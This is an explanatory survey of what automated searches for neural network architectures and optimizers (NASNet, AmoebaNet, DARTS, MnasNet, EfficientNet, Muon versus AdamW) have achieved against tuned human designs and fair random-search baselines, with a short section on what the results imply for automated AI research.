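# What automated searches for neural architectures and optimizers have found, and what that says about the ideas left

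## What automated search looks for and how its yield is measured

Automated search in machine learning uses a program to propose, test and select parts of a learning system that people otherwise design by hand. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) traces the idea to 1989, when Miller and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to propose the layouts of neural networks. It became a mainstream research topic after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, at Google, published a search in 2016 that produced competitive networks on two standard benchmarks. Researchers have since used programs to search for activation functions, optimizers and whole learning algorithms. The results are also evidence about how many useful ideas in machine learning remain to be found.

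### Training a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture is the set of operations it applies to an input and the way those operations connect. Most of the operations only multiply and add, and a chain of such operations is equivalent to a single one of the same kind, so designers insert a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, between them. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes a compact network with 1.97 million weights that sorts the images in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of 60,000 small photographs, into ten classes. The network uses seven convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image, and an activation function called GELU, which lets large positive values through and flattens negative ones towards zero.

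Training adjusts the network's weights. The program feeds a batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error of the outputs. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicted each next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The optimizer is the rule for changing the weights based on the gradients. The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent, subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small constant called the learning rate.

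For years the dominant optimizer for language models has been AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, derived from an older one called Adam. For a weight $w$ with gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, the form in common use is:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

AdamW then divides each average by a correction that approaches 1 as training goes on, $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v_t = v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$, and updates the weight:

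$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the gradient, which smooths out noise between batches, and $v$ is a running average of its square. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ gives every weight a step roughly the size of the learning rate $\eta$, whether its gradients are typically large or tiny. The hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The factor $1-\eta\lambda$ applies weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step.

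That factor separates AdamW from Adam. Earlier practice added a penalty on large weights to the loss itself, so Adam divided the penalty's gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ too, and weights with large gradients shrank less than the rest. Loshchilov and Hutter moved the shrinking outside the division and measured a relative improvement of about 15% in test error on image tasks. An optimizer search can express edits of this size. Lion, found by such a search, drops $v$ and uses only the sign of an averaged gradient.

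Hyperparameters are the quantities someone must choose before training starts, such as $\eta$, $\lambda$, the two $\beta$s, the number of examples in a batch, and the schedule for raising and lowering the learning rate. Loshchilov and Hutter list 0.001, 0.9, 0.999 and $10^{-8}$ as starting values for $\eta$, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$. Textbook values for $\lambda$ differ by a factor of ten. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 0.01 as the usual setting, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 for language models.

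### Space, searcher and score

Elsken and colleagues break an architecture search into three parts: a search space, which is the set of candidates the search can express; a searcher, which selects what to try next; and a way of scoring candidates. The same division fits searches for optimizers or programs.

A search can find only the designs its search space contains. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) searched over two small modules, called cells, which are stacked into a full network according to a fixed plan. A cell consists of five steps, each of which takes two earlier results, applies one of eight operations to each, and adds the outcomes. A pair of cells can be specified in about $3 \times 10^{29}$ ways, many of them equivalent, but all the resulting networks are stacks of familiar image operations. Elsken and colleagues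 noted early on that using prior knowledge to design the space makes the search easier but introduces human bias. In image classification, they thought it unlikely that searches would find anything much better than existing designs, because the candidates could not differ fundamentally from them.

Most of the computation in a search goes into scoring candidates. Training every candidate in full takes thousands of GPU-days (a GPU is the processor on which networks train), so most searches use a proxy task, a smaller training job that needs less computation. Real and colleagues trained small candidates for 25 passes through the CIFAR-10 data, then enlarged the best few and trained those for 600. Other searches train one large network that contains all candidates as sub-networks and let them share its weights, which reduces the total to a few GPU-days. These shortcuts all rely on candidates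 ranking in a similar order to the one they would have at full size. According to Elsken and colleagues, the ranking can change dramatically when the proxy is too different from the real task.

The searcher can be a random sampler, a second network trained by reinforcement learning with each candidate's accuracy as the reward, or a language model that writes new candidates. It can also use evolution, which needs a fuller explanation because many later searches reuse its loop.

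Real and colleagues first trained and scored a population of 100 random architectures. In each cycle, their program drew 25 of these at random and chose the most accurate as the parent, which is called tournament selection. It copied the parent with one small random change, or mutation, that swapped an operation or rewired an input. It then trained and scored this child, added it to the population and removed the oldest member. The search stopped after 20,000 models. The size of the tournament controls how greedy the search is. With a tournament of one there is no selection, and the method becomes a kind of random search. With 25 draws from 100, the best member enters about 22% of tournaments, so it leaves many descendants without crowding out the rest. Older versions removed the worst member of the tournament instead of the oldest member of the population. Removing the oldest means that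 a lineage survives only if its newly trained descendants keep scoring well, so an architecture that scored well by luck cannot dominate for long.

### What to compare a find with

Three different comparisons go by the names "random search" and "baseline", and much confusion in this literature comes from mixing them up.

The random-sampling baseline uses the same space, scoring and number of trials as the search being tested, but draws every candidate independently. Evolution has to beat this baseline to show that selection contributed something, because a tie means the credit belongs to whoever designed the space. Li and Talwalkar (2019) complained in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* that earlier papers had handicapped the baseline, some by giving it only a few trials and others by training every random candidate to the end, when stopping weak ones early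 would have used far less compute. Their own version was competitive with leading methods.

Random search over hyperparameters keeps the architecture and optimizer fixed and randomly samples only settings such as the learning rate. It measures how much ordinary tuning improves results without any new idea. It is easy to confuse with architecture search because, as Li and Talwalkar note, choosing an architecture is formally a special case of choosing hyperparameters.

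Comparison with a tuned human design is the hardest of these tests, and the one that matters most to someone who wants to train a better model. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tuned AdamW and each of its rivals one hyperparameter at a time. They tried a grid of values while holding the other hyperparameters fixed, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until nothing improved. In a recipe that many optimizer papers had copied from GPT-3, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training of a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast, as large a gain as most of the new optimizers claimed. Copying the baseline's settings to the challenger is no fairer, because the best values can differ between optimizers. The best weight decay $\lambda$ was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for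 Lion.

A search result can pass one of these tests and fail another. Evolution may beat random sampling in a space where every candidate is worse than a well-tuned human design. In a very good space, even random sampling may beat the human design.

### From a loss difference to a compute multiplier

The yield of a search is what it found, measured by the size of the gain over a tuned baseline, by transfer (whether the gain holds on larger models, other data or longer training) and by adoption. The most useful unit for the size of the gain is the compute multiplier, or speedup, which is how many times as much training compute the old method needs to reach the same loss as the new one.

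Wen and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter language model on 6 billion tokens. AdamW finished at a loss of 3.264, and Muon, a newer human-designed optimizer, at 3.224. The gap of 0.040 means little until one asks how much longer AdamW would have to train to close it. In the curve that Wen and colleagues fitted to their AdamW runs, the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens $D$ is

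$$276.4 \times D^{-0.2804}$$

At 6 billion tokens this part equals 0.501. Closing the gap means lowering it to 0.461, or 0.920 of its value, and for that $D$ must grow by a factor of $0.920^{-1/0.2804} \approx 1.35$. AdamW would need about 8.1 billion tokens. For a model of fixed size, compute grows in proportion to tokens, so Muon's multiplier here is about 1.35x. Interpolating between AdamW's measured losses at 6 and 12 billion tokens gives 1.33x, so the choice of curve hardly matters in this case. (For their own speedup figures Wen and colleagues fit a separate curve to each model size, which can shift the result a little.)

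The same loss gap corresponds to a larger multiplier where the loss curve is flatter. At 520 million parameters and 85 billion tokens, Muon's lead in loss was only 0.013, a third as much, but the multiplier is still about 1.2x.

Counting tokens ignores how much compute each step takes, and optimizers like Muon do extra arithmetic. Careful implementations keep that overhead below 10%, which is small next to a 1.35x gain but could cancel most of a 1.1x gain. The multiplier also depends on what else is in the recipe. When Jordan added a way of setting the starting weights to an early version of his CIFAR-10 recipe, the training time needed fell from 21 passes through the data to 18, a gain of 1.17x. Removing the same trick from the finished recipe raised the training time from 9.9 passes to 12.8, which implies a gain of 1.29x.

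*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that when common components of a small language model were swapped out one at a time, most gave a gain of less than 2x, and all of them together gave less than 10x. By that standard, Muon's 1.35x would be a respectable gain from a single find if it transferred fully, but in tests by Wen and colleagues it shrank to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters.

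Adoption is the slowest of the three measures and the hardest to interpret, since practitioners may keep a recipe that works rather than change it for a modest gain. Its advantage is that they commit their own compute to the methods they adopt. AdamW was adopted this way and is now the default in many software frameworks.

### Why an accuracy point and a 1.1x speedup are hard to compare

Architecture searches on images usually report percentage points of accuracy, while optimizer papers report speedups, and there is no fixed conversion between the two. Jordan's recipes reach 94%, 95% and 96% on CIFAR-10 with $3.6 \times 10^{14}$, $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ and $7.2 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations. Going from 94% to 95% takes 3.9 times the compute, and going from 95% to 96% takes 5.1 times, partly because the more accurate recipes also use larger networks. At those rates, a 1.1x speedup is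 equivalent to 0.06 or 0.07 of a point. Accuracy typically varies by 0.14 of a point between identical runs, so a single pair of runs could not detect such a gain, though about a dozen pairs might.

The speedup calculated from a drop in error also depends on the curve used. One of Jordan's changes, to how the program mirrors training images, lowered the error from 6.26% to 6.13%. That is equivalent to a 27% speedup using a power-law curve, but 52% using straight-line interpolation between the same measurements.

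In language models, a real speedup can leave benchmark accuracy almost unchanged. Wen and colleagues put Muon's speedup at about 1.1x for a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 193 billion tokens, but Muon averaged 66.98% across ten benchmarks, against 67.15% for AdamW. The value of a speedup also depends on how long the training run is. By Jordan's figures, half a percentage point of accuracy near 96% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a speedup of about 2.3x, but that run takes 46 seconds, so the gain is worth far less than a 1.1x speedup on a run that lasts three months.

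### The stock of undiscovered ideas

These measurements give only indirect evidence about the stock of useful undiscovered algorithms, weighted by how much each would improve performance. A search can find only the reachable set, which is the part of that stock that its search space can express, its search method can find within the budget, and its scoring can recognize. A poor yield may therefore mean that few good ideas remain, or that the search could not have found them.

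If large gains remain undiscovered, automated researchers could find them quickly, and AI could improve without more hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which better AI systems do more and faster research, which produces still better systems. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on what they call the returns to research effort. Above 1, research labour grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, from limited data, and calculate that at such values, with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The calculation assumes that returns stay high, which they cannot do once few ideas are left to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts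 the possible gain in software efficiency as high as 100,000x, but says diminishing returns could set in well before that. Reaching 100,000x would take about 120 successive gains of 1.1x, or 17 doublings. A shortage of compute for experiments could also slow progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if research labour substitutes poorly for compute, adding automated researchers raises effective research effort only up to a ceiling. How much compute limits progress depends partly on whether small-scale results hold at larger scale, because researchers who can trust small experiments need far less compute to test an idea.

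## The first large architecture searches, 2016 to 2019

Most of the searches that made the field popular came from Google. These searches designed convolutional networks for images and, less often, recurrent networks for text. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items.

### A network that designs networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a small recurrent network, the controller, to generate each candidate architecture as a list of choices. For every layer, the controller chose a filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each) and a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). It made each choice by assigning a probability to every option and sampling one, which became input to the next choice. It also chose skip connections, which pass a layer's output directly to later layers.

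The program then built the network, trained it for 50 passes through 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward $R$ was the cube of the best accuracy in the last five passes. No gradient runs from that reward back to the controller's choices, so Zoph and Le estimated one from samples with an older rule called REINFORCE:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log P(a_t^{(k)} \mid a_{t-1}^{(k)},\dots,a_1^{(k)};\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

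Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ is the controller's weights, $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the choices that specify architecture $k$, $m$ is the number of architectures in a batch, and $b$ is a running average of earlier results. The update makes the choices that produced a network more likely if it scores above $b$ and less likely if it scores below. Subtracting $b$ makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. The search trained 12,800 networks in all, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs.

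The best searched network had an error of 4.47% on the CIFAR-10 test images. Zoph and Le had simplified the problem for this run by fixing the positions of two pooling layers (which shrink the image) and having the controller specify layers in blocks of three. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which raised the number of weights from 7.1 to 37.4 million and lowered the error to 3.65%. The best human design in their comparison, a DenseNet with 25.6 million weights, had an error of 3.46%. Zoph and Le preferred to compare their network with an earlier DenseNet at 3.74%, because the better one used a weight-saving trick that theirs did not. By either comparison, the search roughly matched human work on images. It also relied on human ideas such as skip connections, whose removal from a smaller searched network raised its error from 5.50% to 7.97%.

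On Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the formula that combines the current word with the memory of earlier ones. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing among 60 equally likely words. A model using the new cell reached 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier design. Part of that gap came from size, since the new model had 54 million weights and the earlier one had 24 million. With 25 million weights, a model using the new cell scored 64.0.

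In Google's translation system, which engineers had tuned for the standard LSTM cell, the new cell raised the score on BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, by 0.5 points, a gain Zoph and Le called "not huge". They released the cell in the TensorFlow library, but language modelling has since moved from recurrent cells to the Transformer. A better network, also found by search, replaced the image network within a year.

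### From whole networks to a repeated cell

The 2016 search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, on tiny images. Running it on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, would have taken far too much compute. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, therefore kept the controller but changed the search space. They searched for two cells: a normal cell, which preserves the size of the image, and a reduction cell, which halves its height and width. People chose how many cells to stack and how many filters to use. Because nothing in a cell depends on image size, a cell found on CIFAR-10 can be stacked into an ImageNet network and trained from scratch.

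For each of the five steps in a cell, the controller chose two operations and how to combine their results. It chose from 13 operations, selected because they were common in human designs. The search trained 20,000 small networks for 20 passes over the training data each, then trained the best 250 in full. It took about 2,000 GPU-days, on faster GPUs than those used in 2016.

The resulting network, NASNet, set a record on CIFAR-10 with an error of 2.40%, against 2.56% for the best human design. Both networks were trained with cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. Without cutout, the human design did better, with an error of 2.86% against 2.97% for NASNet.

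The ImageNet result was stronger. NASNet reached 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 points above the best published human design. SENet, a human design still unpublished at the time, matched that accuracy but needed 42.3 billion multiply-adds per image, about 1.8 times NASNet's 23.8 billion. So the cell did transfer, and its advantage over the best human design was that it needed less computation to run. Some of NASNet's accuracy came from a new training trick that randomly drops connections. Real and colleagues later found that this trick added 0.3 points on ImageNet.

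### Evolution, reinforcement learning and random sampling

Real and colleagues applied the evolutionary loop described earlier to almost the same space. They also made a comparison the field had lacked, running evolution, reinforcement learning and random sampling five times each, with 20,000 models per run and identical code for training and scoring. Evolution improved fastest, reaching the halfway mark in roughly half the time reinforcement learning needed. By the end, evolution and reinforcement learning had similar accuracy, and both were ahead of random sampling. After enlargement, the evolved networks needed fewer operations than those from reinforcement learning.

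Real and colleagues plotted these gaps without stating them as percentages, but other results give an idea of their size. In the NASNet experiments, the best network from reinforcement learning beat the best random one by just over one percentage point on CIFAR-10, after short training. Zoph and colleagues took this small gap as a sign that they had built a good search space. Evolution and reinforcement learning produced almost equally good networks. AmoebaNet-A, the best evolved network, had an error of 3.34% with 3.2 million weights, and NASNet-A had 3.41% with 3.3 million.

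On ImageNet, AmoebaNet-A scored 82.8% at NASNet's size and a record 83.9% when enlarged to 469 million weights. AmoebaNet-D, a variant the researchers edited by hand, won a public contest for the lowest cost of training to a set accuracy on ImageNet. It beat the runner-up, a human-designed ResNet on the same hardware, by 16%, or a little under 1.2x. That gain includes the effects of a hand-chosen learning-rate schedule and lower numerical precision.

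Neither NASNet nor AmoebaNet seems to be in regular use today, except as a comparison in papers. Their search space lasted longer, and Elsken and colleagues list half a dozen later searches that adopted cells.

### Sharing weights and searching by gradient

These searches trained thousands of networks, recorded one number for each and discarded the weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that shares weights between candidates. Each operation at each position in one large network has a single set of weights, which every candidate containing it uses. The program alternates between two phases. It first makes a pass through the training data, updating the shared weights with architectures sampled from the controller. It then updates the controller for about 2,000 steps, using accuracy on a small batch of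 held-out images as the reward. At the end, it samples several architectures, picks the best on one batch and retrains that one from scratch. The whole search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, a reduction of more than 1,000x in GPU-hours.

*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) explains that shared weights prevent any single architecture from reaching its best performance, so the ranking of architectures can be misleading.

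Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller as well. Instead of choosing one operation for a connection between two points in the cell, their method applies all $K$ operations on the menu and takes a weighted average:

$$\text{output}=p_1\,o_1(x)+\dots+p_K\,o_K(x)\quad\text{with}\quad p_k=\frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{e^{\alpha_1}+\dots+e^{\alpha_K}}$$

Here $x$ is the input to the connection and $o_1$ to $o_K$ are the operations, one of which is "no connection". Each $\alpha_k$ is an ordinary number that sets how much its operation counts, and every connection has its own set of them. This is the continuous relaxation: a choice among separate options becomes a set of dials, and gradient descent can turn them. The dials should minimize the loss on held-out data, given network weights $w$ that minimize the loss on training data:

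$$\min_\alpha \mathcal L_{val}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_w \mathcal L_{train}(w,\alpha)$$

Solving this exactly would mean retraining the network after every small change to $\alpha$. DARTS instead replaces $w^*(\alpha)$ with the weights after a single training step, $w-\xi\nabla_w\mathcal L_{train}(w,\alpha)$, where $\xi$ is the step size. It alternates between updating $\alpha$ and updating $w$. When the search ends, DARTS keeps the two strongest incoming connections at each point, each with its strongest operation, and trains the resulting network from scratch. When Liu and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ and $w$ in turn on all the data together, without separating held-out data from training data, the error rose to 4.16%, worse than random search.

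They compared the cost and quality of cells from the different searches, all at 2.8 to 4.6 million weights and with cutout:

| Source of the cell | Search cost (GPU-days) | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A (reinforcement learning) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B (evolution) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS (shared weights) | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS (gradient) | 4 | 2.76% |
| Best of 24 random cells | 4 | 3.29% |

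DARTS thus cut search compute by a factor of 500 or more and lost 0.1 or 0.2 points of accuracy. Even that loss is uncertain, because NASNet-A had an error of 2.83% when Liu and colleagues retrained it in their own setup. The search in the table that used the most compute beat a random search of 24 architectures by about 0.7 points, and in later tests searches like ENAS and DARTS had an even smaller advantage over random search.

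The language results were weaker. On Penn Treebank, Pham and colleagues reported a perplexity of 55.8, far better than the 2016 cell. But their table also includes a plain LSTM that reached 59.5 after careful tuning, with fewer than half the weights of the 2016 cell. When Liu and colleagues trained the ENAS cell in their setup, it scored 58.6. The DARTS cell scored 55.7, about the same as the best human design at 56.0. On WikiText-2, a second text collection, the DARTS cell scored 69.6, well behind that design's 63.3. Liu and colleagues suggested that Penn Treebank was too small to serve as a proxy.

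The ENAS and DARTS cells appear to have no practical use now, but the DARTS method is still current in research. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) presents it as the way to make gradient-based search possible.

### Networks for phones

The searches that reached wide use started from a human design and aimed at speed on a particular device. *MnasNet* (2018) measures speed directly because networks with similar operation counts can run at different speeds. The small version of NASNet and MobileNet, a human design for phones, need almost the same number of multiply-adds (564 and 575 million), but on a Pixel phone NASNet took 183 milliseconds per image and MobileNet took 113. NASNet's lead in accuracy was also less secure than it had looked. The 2017 NASNet paper reported 74.0% for NASNet and 70.9% for ShuffleNet, another human design. *MnasNet* lists ShuffleNet at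 73.7%, with the same operation count as in the 2017 comparison.

The MnasNet search timed every candidate on a real phone and rewarded

$$ACC(m)\times\left[\frac{LAT(m)}{T}\right]^{-0.07}$$

where $ACC(m)$ is the accuracy of model $m$, $LAT(m)$ its running time and $T$ the target, 75 milliseconds. Doubling the running time multiplies the reward by about 0.95, so a slower network has to earn its time with about 5% more accuracy in relative terms. The space was a set of variations on MobileNetV2, a later human design: one layer more or fewer in each block, filter counts of 0.75, 1 or 1.25 times the original, and a choice of operations. Unlike NASNet's repeated cell, it allowed the blocks to differ from one another. The controller tried about 8,000 models, training each for five passes through ImageNet itself.

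The main searched network scored 75.2% in 78 milliseconds, while MobileNetV2 scored 72.0% in 75. A wider MobileNetV2 came within half a point of the searched network but took 143 milliseconds, so the searched network was 1.8 times as fast at similar accuracy. It could also use squeeze-and-excitation, a human-designed module that reweights a layer's outputs. A search without that module reached 74.5%, so the arrangement of the layers accounts for at most 2.5 points of the 3.2-point gain over MobileNetV2.

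*Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) took MnasNet as the starting point for its larger model. A second program, NetAdapt, repeatedly tried shrinking individual layers, retrained each variant briefly and kept the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and time. The engineers then made changes by hand that lay outside the search space. They reorganized the last layers, which saved 7 milliseconds, and halved the number of filters in the first layer, which saved 2. They also replaced the activation function in part of the network with a version of Swish that needs less computation. Swish had itself been found by a search. The finished network matched MnasNet's accuracy of 75.2% and ran in 51 milliseconds instead of 71. The hand edits to the first and last layers account for nearly half of that saving.

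MnasNet is now used mainly through its descendants, such as MobileNetV3. *Hybrid Deep Learning for Traceability and Classification of Industrial Slate Tiles* (2026) uses the small version of MobileNetV3 as its image classifier.

### EfficientNet: a searched base and a scaling rule

In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) searched the MnasNet space again, penalizing arithmetic operations instead of running time. EfficientNet-B0, the resulting model, scored 77.1% with 0.39 billion operations, while the human-designed ResNet-50 scored 76.0% with 4.1 billion. The largest MnasNet had already scored 76.7% with 0.40 billion, so the new search gained only 0.4 points over it.

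The larger EfficientNets came from a rule that Tan and Le devised themselves. People usually enlarged a network in one dimension: more layers (depth), more filters per layer (width) or bigger input images (resolution). The rule enlarges all three together, multiplying them by $\alpha^\phi$, $\beta^\phi$ and $\gamma^\phi$, with

$$\alpha\cdot\beta^2\cdot\gamma^2\approx 2$$

Computation grows in proportion to depth but to the square of width and of resolution, so each increase of 1 in $\phi$ roughly doubles it. A small grid search on B0 gave $\alpha=1.2$, $\beta=1.1$ and $\gamma=1.15$. Tan and Le also applied joint scaling to human designs, which makes it possible to separate the rule from the search:

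| Base network | Origin | ImageNet accuracy before scaling | Best scaling in one dimension | Joint scaling | Billion operations after joint scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | human | 70.6% | 74.2% | 75.6% | 2.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | human | 72.0% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50 | human | 76.0% | 78.1% | 78.8% | 16.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | search | 77.3% | 79.1% | 81.1% | 1.8 |

With a similar number of operations, the scaling rule added 0.6 to 1.4 points to the accuracy of the human-designed networks and 2.0 points to that of the searched one. The base network mattered more. EfficientNet-B2 scored 80.1% with 1.0 billion operations, 2.7 points above the scaled MobileNetV2, which used 1.3 billion.

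That 2.7 is the most the search could have contributed. B0 uses the same type of block as MobileNetV2, with squeeze-and-excitation added, and Tan and Le trained their networks with Swish and a set of image distortions called AutoAugment. They credit the gain to the architecture, the scaling and better training settings, but don't say how much each contributed. The largest model, B7, reached 84.3% with 66 million weights, matching an enlarged AmoebaNet with 557 million. EfficientNet was still in use years later, and *Google is all you need* (2025), a paper on lightweight classifiers, describes it together with MobileNetV3.

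## Random search and retrained human designs catch up, 2019 to 2022

Most of the searches described so far had been compared only with weak versions of random search. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with a single random architecture, and Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with at most 24. From 2019, several groups made fairer comparisons, and others retrained older human designs with the training recipes introduced with the searched networks.

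### Random search on an equal budget

Li and Talwalkar tested two kinds of random search in the DARTS search space. The first stops training weak candidates early. It trains each random architecture for one pass through the data, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats this up to 300 passes. On CIFAR-10, early stopping cut the average training time per architecture from about 4 GPU-hours to 19 GPU-minutes, so the search covered more than 700 architectures in 9 GPU-days. On Penn Treebank, it covered more than 300 in 2 GPU-days.

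The other kind shares weights, as ENAS does, but trains them on architectures picked at random rather than by a controller. The program then scores thousands of random architectures with the shared weights and retrains the best one from scratch.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% (best retraining 2.85%) |
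| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% (best retraining 2.71%) |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| ENAS, rerun by Liu and colleagues | 58.6 | 2.91% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% (best retraining 2.62%) |

Random search with early stopping did about as well as ENAS on CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank. The CIFAR-10 comparison uses the best retraining run for random search, because the ENAS figures are also best results. On Penn Treebank, the published ENAS perplexity is 0.1 lower, but Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce it, even starting from the published architecture.

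The perplexity of 55.5 was a record for a searched cell, but it was partly due to luck, since a second run with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) reached only 56.5. On CIFAR-10, six runs of random search with shared weights averaged 2.92% error. DARTS beat that method by 0.14 points and early stopping by 0.25, on similar budgets.

Human designs were still ahead on Penn Treebank. An LSTM with a more flexible output layer had a perplexity of 54.4 in Li and Talwalkar's table, better than the 56.0 that Liu and colleagues had listed for it. Ordinary hyperparameter tuning improved another LSTM from 57.3 to 56.3, matching the published ENAS result.

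Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods that had appeared at three leading conferences since 2018. Exact reproduction requires the search code, the final training code, the random seeds, and a record of any extra tuning. Six papers came with search code and none with seeds, so nobody could reproduce any of them exactly. Most reported only the best architecture found, apparently from a single search. Longer training also changed the rankings in Li and Talwalkar's four DARTS trials, where the architecture that was best after 100 passes was the worst after 600.

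### What the searcher adds

*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) compared ten runs each of ENAS, DARTS and a third method, NAO, with ten random architectures from the same space, all trained in the same way. On Penn Treebank, the random cells averaged a perplexity of 60.1, and the three searches averaged 59.9, 60.6 and 62.0. On CIFAR-10, the random networks averaged about 96.5% accuracy and the searched ones 96.6% to 96.9%. ENAS and NAO beat the random networks on CIFAR-10 by a statistically significant margin, but it was less than half a percentage point.

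Either the search spaces contained nothing much better, or the searches were missing it. To find out, Yu and colleagues reduced the recurrent space to 32 cells and trained each one ten times. None of the searches ever found the best cell, and DARTS never found any of the top five.

They traced much of the failure to weight sharing. They compared the shared-weight ranking with the true one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau averaged −0.004 for the recurrent cells and 0.195 in a large space of image cells. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) also reports a correlation too weak to pick out good networks reliably.

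When Yu and colleagues gave the searches true accuracies instead of estimates from shared weights, the average accuracy of ENAS's choices rose from 91.8% to 93.5%, and that of NAO's from 92.6% to 93.1%. They put the chance of beating random sampling at about 90% for both, up from 7% for ENAS and 62% for NAO. But their formula assumes only ten random draws. The best cell from ten NAO runs ranked 3,543rd out of 423,624, and about 120 random draws would be expected to produce one as good. The experiment is strong evidence against weight sharing, but much weaker evidence that the searches beat a random search with as many evaluations.

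*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) extended the comparison to eight search methods and five image datasets. For each pairing of method and dataset, they trained eight searched and eight random architectures with the same recipe. The searched networks were worse on average than the random ones in 13 of the 40 pairings, and only one method beat random sampling on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain over random sampling was 0.69 points.

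Training made a much larger difference. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space with ten recipes. The plainest recipe was 600 passes through the training data with no extras. The fullest used 1,500 passes, wider layers, image distortions, cutout, randomly dropped connections and an auxiliary output partway through the network, and its accuracy was more than 3 points higher. With it, the best of the eight networks reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result.

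They also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space with its standard recipe. Accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The published DARTS result, 97.24%, is less than one standard deviation above the mean. Deliberately choosing poor operations lowered the average by only 0.18 points. Retraining a network with another seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, which was enough to reshuffle the ranking (Kendall's tau was 0.48).

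### A table of every candidate

In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) evaluated an entire search space. They limited cells to seven nodes, nine connections and three operations, which left about 423,000 distinct cells, and trained each one on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four training lengths. This took more than 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Other researchers can now test a search method by looking up these results instead of training the networks themselves.

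More than half the cells exceed 90% accuracy. The best averages 94.32%, compared with 93.12% for a cell modelled on ResNet and 92.95% for one modelled on Inception, both human designs. An exhaustive search therefore gained 1.2 points over the ResNet cell. Part of that gain came from using more computation, since both human cells were close to the best available for the amount of computation used to train them.

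Only 11 other cells are within two standard errors of the best one, and a random draw from the encoding that the searches used has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being one of these 12.

Ying and colleagues used the table to run each search method 500 times. Real and colleagues' evolutionary loop overtook random search after about 25 architectures, matched its final result in about a fifth of the time, and kept improving. Two methods that use past results to predict which candidates will do well performed similarly, while a third was no better than random search. Li and Talwalkar had proposed judging a search method by how much more compute random search needs to do as well. By that measure, evolution reduces search compute by about 5x here, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to train the network it finds.

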